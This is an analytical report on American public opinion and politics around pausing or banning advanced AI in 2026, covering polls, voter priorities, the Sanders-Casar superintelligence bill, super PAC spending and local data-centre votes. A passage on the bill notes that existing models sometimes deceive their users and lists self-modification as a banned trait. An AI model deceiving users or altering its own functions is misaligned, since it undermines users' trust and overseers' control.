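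Even very large majorities often fail to get the policy changes they want. Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) examined 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. When 80% of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time. This average covers issues from taxes to wars, so it is not a forecast for AI. But it shows how much the American system favours people who want to keep existing policy, and on AI those are the opponents of a slowdown.

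Majority support is not always enough to pass a law. In 2013, for example, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on more gun buyers, but the proposal got 54 votes in the Senate and needed 60. Many opponents of gun control vote on that issue alone, while most supporters have other priorities.

Opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) food had more success. *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2021) describes two ways the public has shaped technology. Consumers can refuse a product, as many Europeans did with GM food, or citizens can protest, campaign and vote. In referendums, Austrians (1978) and Italians (2011) voted to ban nuclear power, and the Swiss (2017) voted to phase it out.

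Several of these decisions resemble a pause or a partial ban. In 2016, 54% of Swiss voters rejected a fixed deadline for closing the country's nuclear reactors. Six months later, 58% accepted a law that banned new reactors but let existing ones run as long as they were safe. A ban on superintelligence would treat today's AI in roughly the same way. In 1999, several European governments said they would block approvals of new GM crops until the European Union had rules for labelling and tracing them, and the block lasted until 2004. In 1976, California's voters rejected strict limits on nuclear power by two to one, but the state's legislature barred new plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of the waste, a condition still in force almost half a century later.

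The comparison with AI is imperfect. The United States has no national referendums, so a majority can't bypass Congress as Italians and Austrians bypassed their parliaments. The Italian vote also came three months after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Consumers probably won't do much to slow AI either, since about half of American adults already use chatbots, whereas Europeans could easily give up GM food.

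### A low priority for voters

Majority support for a slowdown puts little pressure on politicians when those voters choose candidates based on other issues. AI Impacts noted that fewer than 1% of Americans named AI as the most important issue in 2023. This had hardly changed in 2026, according to polls including Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey*, Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* and a July survey by the Pew Research Center.

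| Date | Source and sample | What people chose | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Gallup, cited by AI Impacts; US adults | Most important problem | Under 1% |
| May 2026 | Navigator Research; 1,500 likely voters in contested congressional districts | Top priority for Congress | 1% |
| June 2026 | Puck; voters | Biggest issue facing the country | 1% |
| July 2026 | Pew Research Center; 2,779 registered voters | The one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss | Under 4% |

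Puck's respondents picked from a list of 16 issues that included AI, which should have made AI easier to choose. 1% picked it first and 3% second, for a total of 4%, while 46% put the cost of living first or second.

People do call AI urgent when a pollster asks about it alone. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of registered voters in May thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of Americans were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, compared with 44% about people being unable to find work and 56% about petrol prices. These results don't contradict Puck's, because people can consider many issues urgent but have only one vote to cast.

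A rough calculation shows how much a party might gain. Suppose a share *s* of voters decide by AI policy alone, and that they would otherwise have split evenly between the parties. If a share *f* of them favour a slowdown and a share *o* oppose it, a party that backs one against a party that doesn't would improve its lead by:

gain in lead = *s* × (*f* − *o*)

In one recent poll, 68% favoured a bill to pause AI and 25% opposed it. With that split, a candidate who backs a pause would gain a net 0.4 points if 1% of voters decide on this issue and 1.7 points if 4% do. Either gain could swing only a close race. The gain might be somewhat larger, since people who worry more about AI are also more likely to support a pause.

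AI researchers and executives issued their warnings in September 2026, after all of these polls, but the warnings did not turn the midterms into a vote on AI. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. That leaves roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues, including immigration, health care and AI. Some of the economic answers may still reflect worry about AI, because a voter who blames data centres for a higher electricity bill would probably answer "the economy".

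Senior congressional staff seem to have judged the public's priorities correctly. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that only 6% of them expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterms, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living.

Low salience doesn't rule out a slowdown, but it gives organised interests more influence over the decision. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010) that business usually gets its way on issues that voters ignore. Business is divided on AI. Some leaders of AI companies asked for more government oversight in autumn 2026, so companies and officials could agree to a slowdown even if few voters had demanded one. But those leaders could also settle for much weaker rules than the public says it wants.

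### Neither party has won the issue

In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 23% of Americans trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither party could do a good job. Labow also reports that 31% approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI. In July, Daniller and colleagues found that 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy, while 73% sided with one party or the other on economic policy.

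Either party could benefit from an issue that neither has claimed. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) describes a survey that asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 24% answered "about the same", the most for any area. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the centre, sees "real potential rewards to either party" that can convince the public it has the right approach. But 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Harris would have done better on AI. That 65-point gap was the smallest in the survey, but it gives little reason to think voters would judge a party's AI plan on its merits.

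A party that proposes a pause must also persuade people that the government could run one. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that in May two-thirds of Americans thought US policy probably or certainly would not ensure appropriate use. This distrust could increase support for a pause among people who prefer a simple ban because they don't trust regulators to make fine judgements, but reduce it among people who don't want to give the government any new power over technology.

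Democrats have been more willing to oppose data centres than AI itself. In August 2026 Representative Ro Khanna told Axios that he supported a pause on data-centre construction in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. In September two governors who might run for president in 2028 took steps much milder than a pause. Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Gavin Newsom of California sped up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. Both moves suggest that ambitious politicians see some gain in looking serious about AI.

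Campaign spending may make politicians more cautious. Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, made an example of Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two main AI networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores in a congressional primary, 42% of all their spending on primaries. Bores lost, which doesn't show that the money decided the race, but politicians considering similar bills would have noticed the spending.

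The industry did worse in November. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that candidates backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the next morning. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Public First, a super PAC network that shares its name with the British pollster, called the result "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation.

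The elections showed that the industry's spending can fail, but they didn't show that voters had punished its candidates for opposing regulation. About $170 million of the $250 million came from the crypto industry, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Democrats won control of Congress that night, so many Republicans would have lost whoever paid for their advertising. AI super PACs also avoided the closest contests. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how they changed tactics in response to hostility from both parties, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

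### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His office announced the legislation on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September.

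Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would pause advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Companies would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill's definition of superintelligence covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

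Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Under a strict reading, the ban could cover some existing models, since they sometimes deceive their users. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs.

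In the Data for Progress poll, 68% of likely voters supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Support among independents was 70%, nearly as high as among Democrats. If the sample of about 1,300 were random, the 43-point lead would have a margin of error of about 5 points, so sampling error can't explain the majority.

It is less clear what the majority supported. Common Dreams reported the results two weeks before the bill's text came out, so respondents can't have weighed its full terms, including the prison sentences. The proposal also combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, and some supporters may have wanted only one. The results came out the day after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, so the publicity that followed is unlikely to explain the 68%.

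A second poll also suggests public support for a ban on superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Bryson Gillette survey of 1,000 registered voters from late September, in which 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI. People's tendency to agree with survey questions would, if anything, have lowered that figure. But it is easier to oppose what companies do than to support a particular law against it.

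### Other bills, and the president

Other members of Congress have proposed less drastic measures. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, describes three bills that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None of the bills in the table had become law by early December.

| Proposal | What it would add | Effect on the pace of AI |
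|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A new department and federal approval before deployment | A pause until rules exist, and a permanent ban on superintelligence |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for some harm by their models | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Releases might take longer |
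| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Probably small unless the regulator blocks a model |

Among the milder bills, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to a slowdown, and it has one Republican backer. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is a long time at the current speed of AI development.

Cappelletti thought the Sanders-Casar bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The Democrats' victory changes that from January 2027, but only partly. Most bills still need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Trump could veto any that passed, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A treaty with China would also need two-thirds of the Senate. None of this is possible without many Republicans, so opinion among Republican voters matters more than the national average. The 63% of them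 who supported the Sanders-Casar proposal would be enough to make it somewhat safer politically for a Republican senator to support it, if those voters cared about the issue.

Trump's statements have shifted. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Eight days later at the United Nations, Roll Call reports, he attacked a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the US far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that the US opposed "any form of robust regulation". Given these mixed statements, he might sign a modest safety bill, particularly if China joined, but almost certainly not a pause that applied only to American companies.

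People who want limits on AI also disagree about how to deal with China. Casar told reporters that some critics, including people in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union. The bill would require the government to seek agreements with other countries, but as written, the American pause could begin before any were reached.

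### A nearer target

A data centre is easier to oppose than AI in general because it is in a specific place, residents can see how it might harm them, and local officials often have the power to stop it. Zhang's chapter gives a similar example from Britain in 2020, when hundreds of students protested against an algorithm that had predicted their exam grades, and officials withdrew the grades. The students had a specific complaint, and someone in government could settle it at once.

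In the Annenberg survey of February and March 2026, 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. Among those who took a side, 70% were opposed. That figure is a better guide to a referendum, where people can't vote "neutral", though neutral residents who vote might split differently.

In November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). The same article cites a Bloomberg report that only one town voted in favour of data centres. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution. Ten Ohio cities and villages voted on charter amendments backed by the campaign group Conserve Ohio. *Data Centers Were on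 the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that all ten passed and that several Ohio measures won more than 70% of the vote.

These places are not typical of the country, because measures mostly reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. Still, the votes are stronger evidence than a poll, because people had to turn out, the result was binding in many places, and a town that refused a data centre also gave up any taxes and jobs it would have brought.

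Data centres also featured in larger races. Ruddock reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine had both called for a pause on construction, and that Democrats won control of Georgia's Public Service Commission after a fight over electricity bills. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win, but Ruddock notes that a single issue rarely decides a state or national race.

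Few of these voters seem to have been trying to slow AI itself. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and the economic effects of AI among their concerns. In a poll covered by RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*, 14% said their main concern about data centres was a negative view of AI itself, compared with 18% each for water and energy. A company that paid for its own power plants and used less water might win over many opponents, and several of the largest companies signed a White House pledge in March to supply their own energy.

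Some campaigners want to combine opposition to data centres with efforts to slow AI development. William Lawrence, who won a Democratic nomination for Congress in Michigan partly by opposing data centres, called for a pause on both their construction and the development of AI models. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national halt to building and expanding AI data centres. Other Democrats attacked their bill as "China First", according to BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated* (2026), so even limits on data centres are harder to win at the national level.

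Local restrictions on data centres could slow AI, since companies need them to train and run their models. A developer that one town turns away can usually try another, so restrictions in 40 towns will make little difference. A halt across Georgia, where companies are building heavily, would matter more, though some construction would move to other states or abroad. These restrictions also affect all AI, including AI for medical research, and they end when local objections end, whether or not anyone has shown that AI is safe.

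### Three readings of the same polls

Campaigners for strict limits on AI interpret the polls as a mandate. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) collects dozens of polls and concludes that lawmakers who side with the industry are going against public opinion. In one of them, a 2024 YouGov poll, Americans wanted more regulation of AI than of any of the other 39 industries listed. This reading can still be right if AI is a low priority for voters, because Congress passes many laws that few voters think about. If most voters in both parties approve of a pause and hardly anyone strongly opposes it, a politician can support it at little risk.

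Different pollsters, using different samples, have found large majorities across parties, which supports this reading. So does the 68% support for the Sanders-Casar proposal. But most of the polls in Public Citizen's collection are about regulation, including rules on deepfakes and children's chatbots, and only a few are about slowing or pausing AI. The collection also includes an Ipsos poll from March 2026 in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% felt that people need to keep up with AI's advance. At least 42% must have agreed with both. These answers are compatible, but they don't show that the public has turned against AI.

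The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) draws a narrower conclusion from the institute's June 2026 poll: most voters want measures to make AI safe to deploy, rather than a ban or a free hand for companies. Its best evidence is a forced-choice question in which respondents preferred mandatory standards to a temporary ban by 66% to 21%. Standards may also be easier to pass. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that takes superintelligence seriously, praised Sanders and Casar but called for "a more measured approach". If groups like this won't endorse a ban, its sponsors will struggle to find 60 senators to vote for it.

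That forced choice assumed that the standards would work, and standards and pauses are less distinct in law than in a survey question. A rule that bars companies from releasing a model until they prove it safe becomes a pause if no company can prove it. California's rule on nuclear waste became a lasting halt to new reactors in the same way. Public support for standards could therefore lead to a slowdown, even though few people chose one when a pollster offered it by name.

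Sceptics think that support for a slowdown would shrink in a real political fight. People give up nothing by saying yes to a pollster, hardly anyone chooses a candidate based on AI, and most Americans have heard little of the case against a slowdown. In the Annenberg survey, 57% expected AI to help medical research, so opponents could run advertisements saying that a pause would delay cures. They could also warn about China.

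Majority support can disappear quickly, as it did before California's 2012 vote on labelling GM food. That September, a poll by the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times found 61% for the measure and 25% against, a split similar to that on the Sanders-Casar proposal. After opponents spent about $45 million on a campaign that stressed higher food prices, the measure lost with just under 49% of the vote. Labels are a far milder demand than a pause, and the companies with most to lose from an AI pause are much richer than those that opposed labelling.

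Polls that have tested counterarguments only partly support the sceptics. One found that support for limits fell sharply after questions about China, but it had no comparison group. Majorities still favoured regulation after balanced briefings, though they weren't asked about a pause. A state referendum on AI development, with well-funded campaigns on both sides, would be a harder test of public support than any poll so far.
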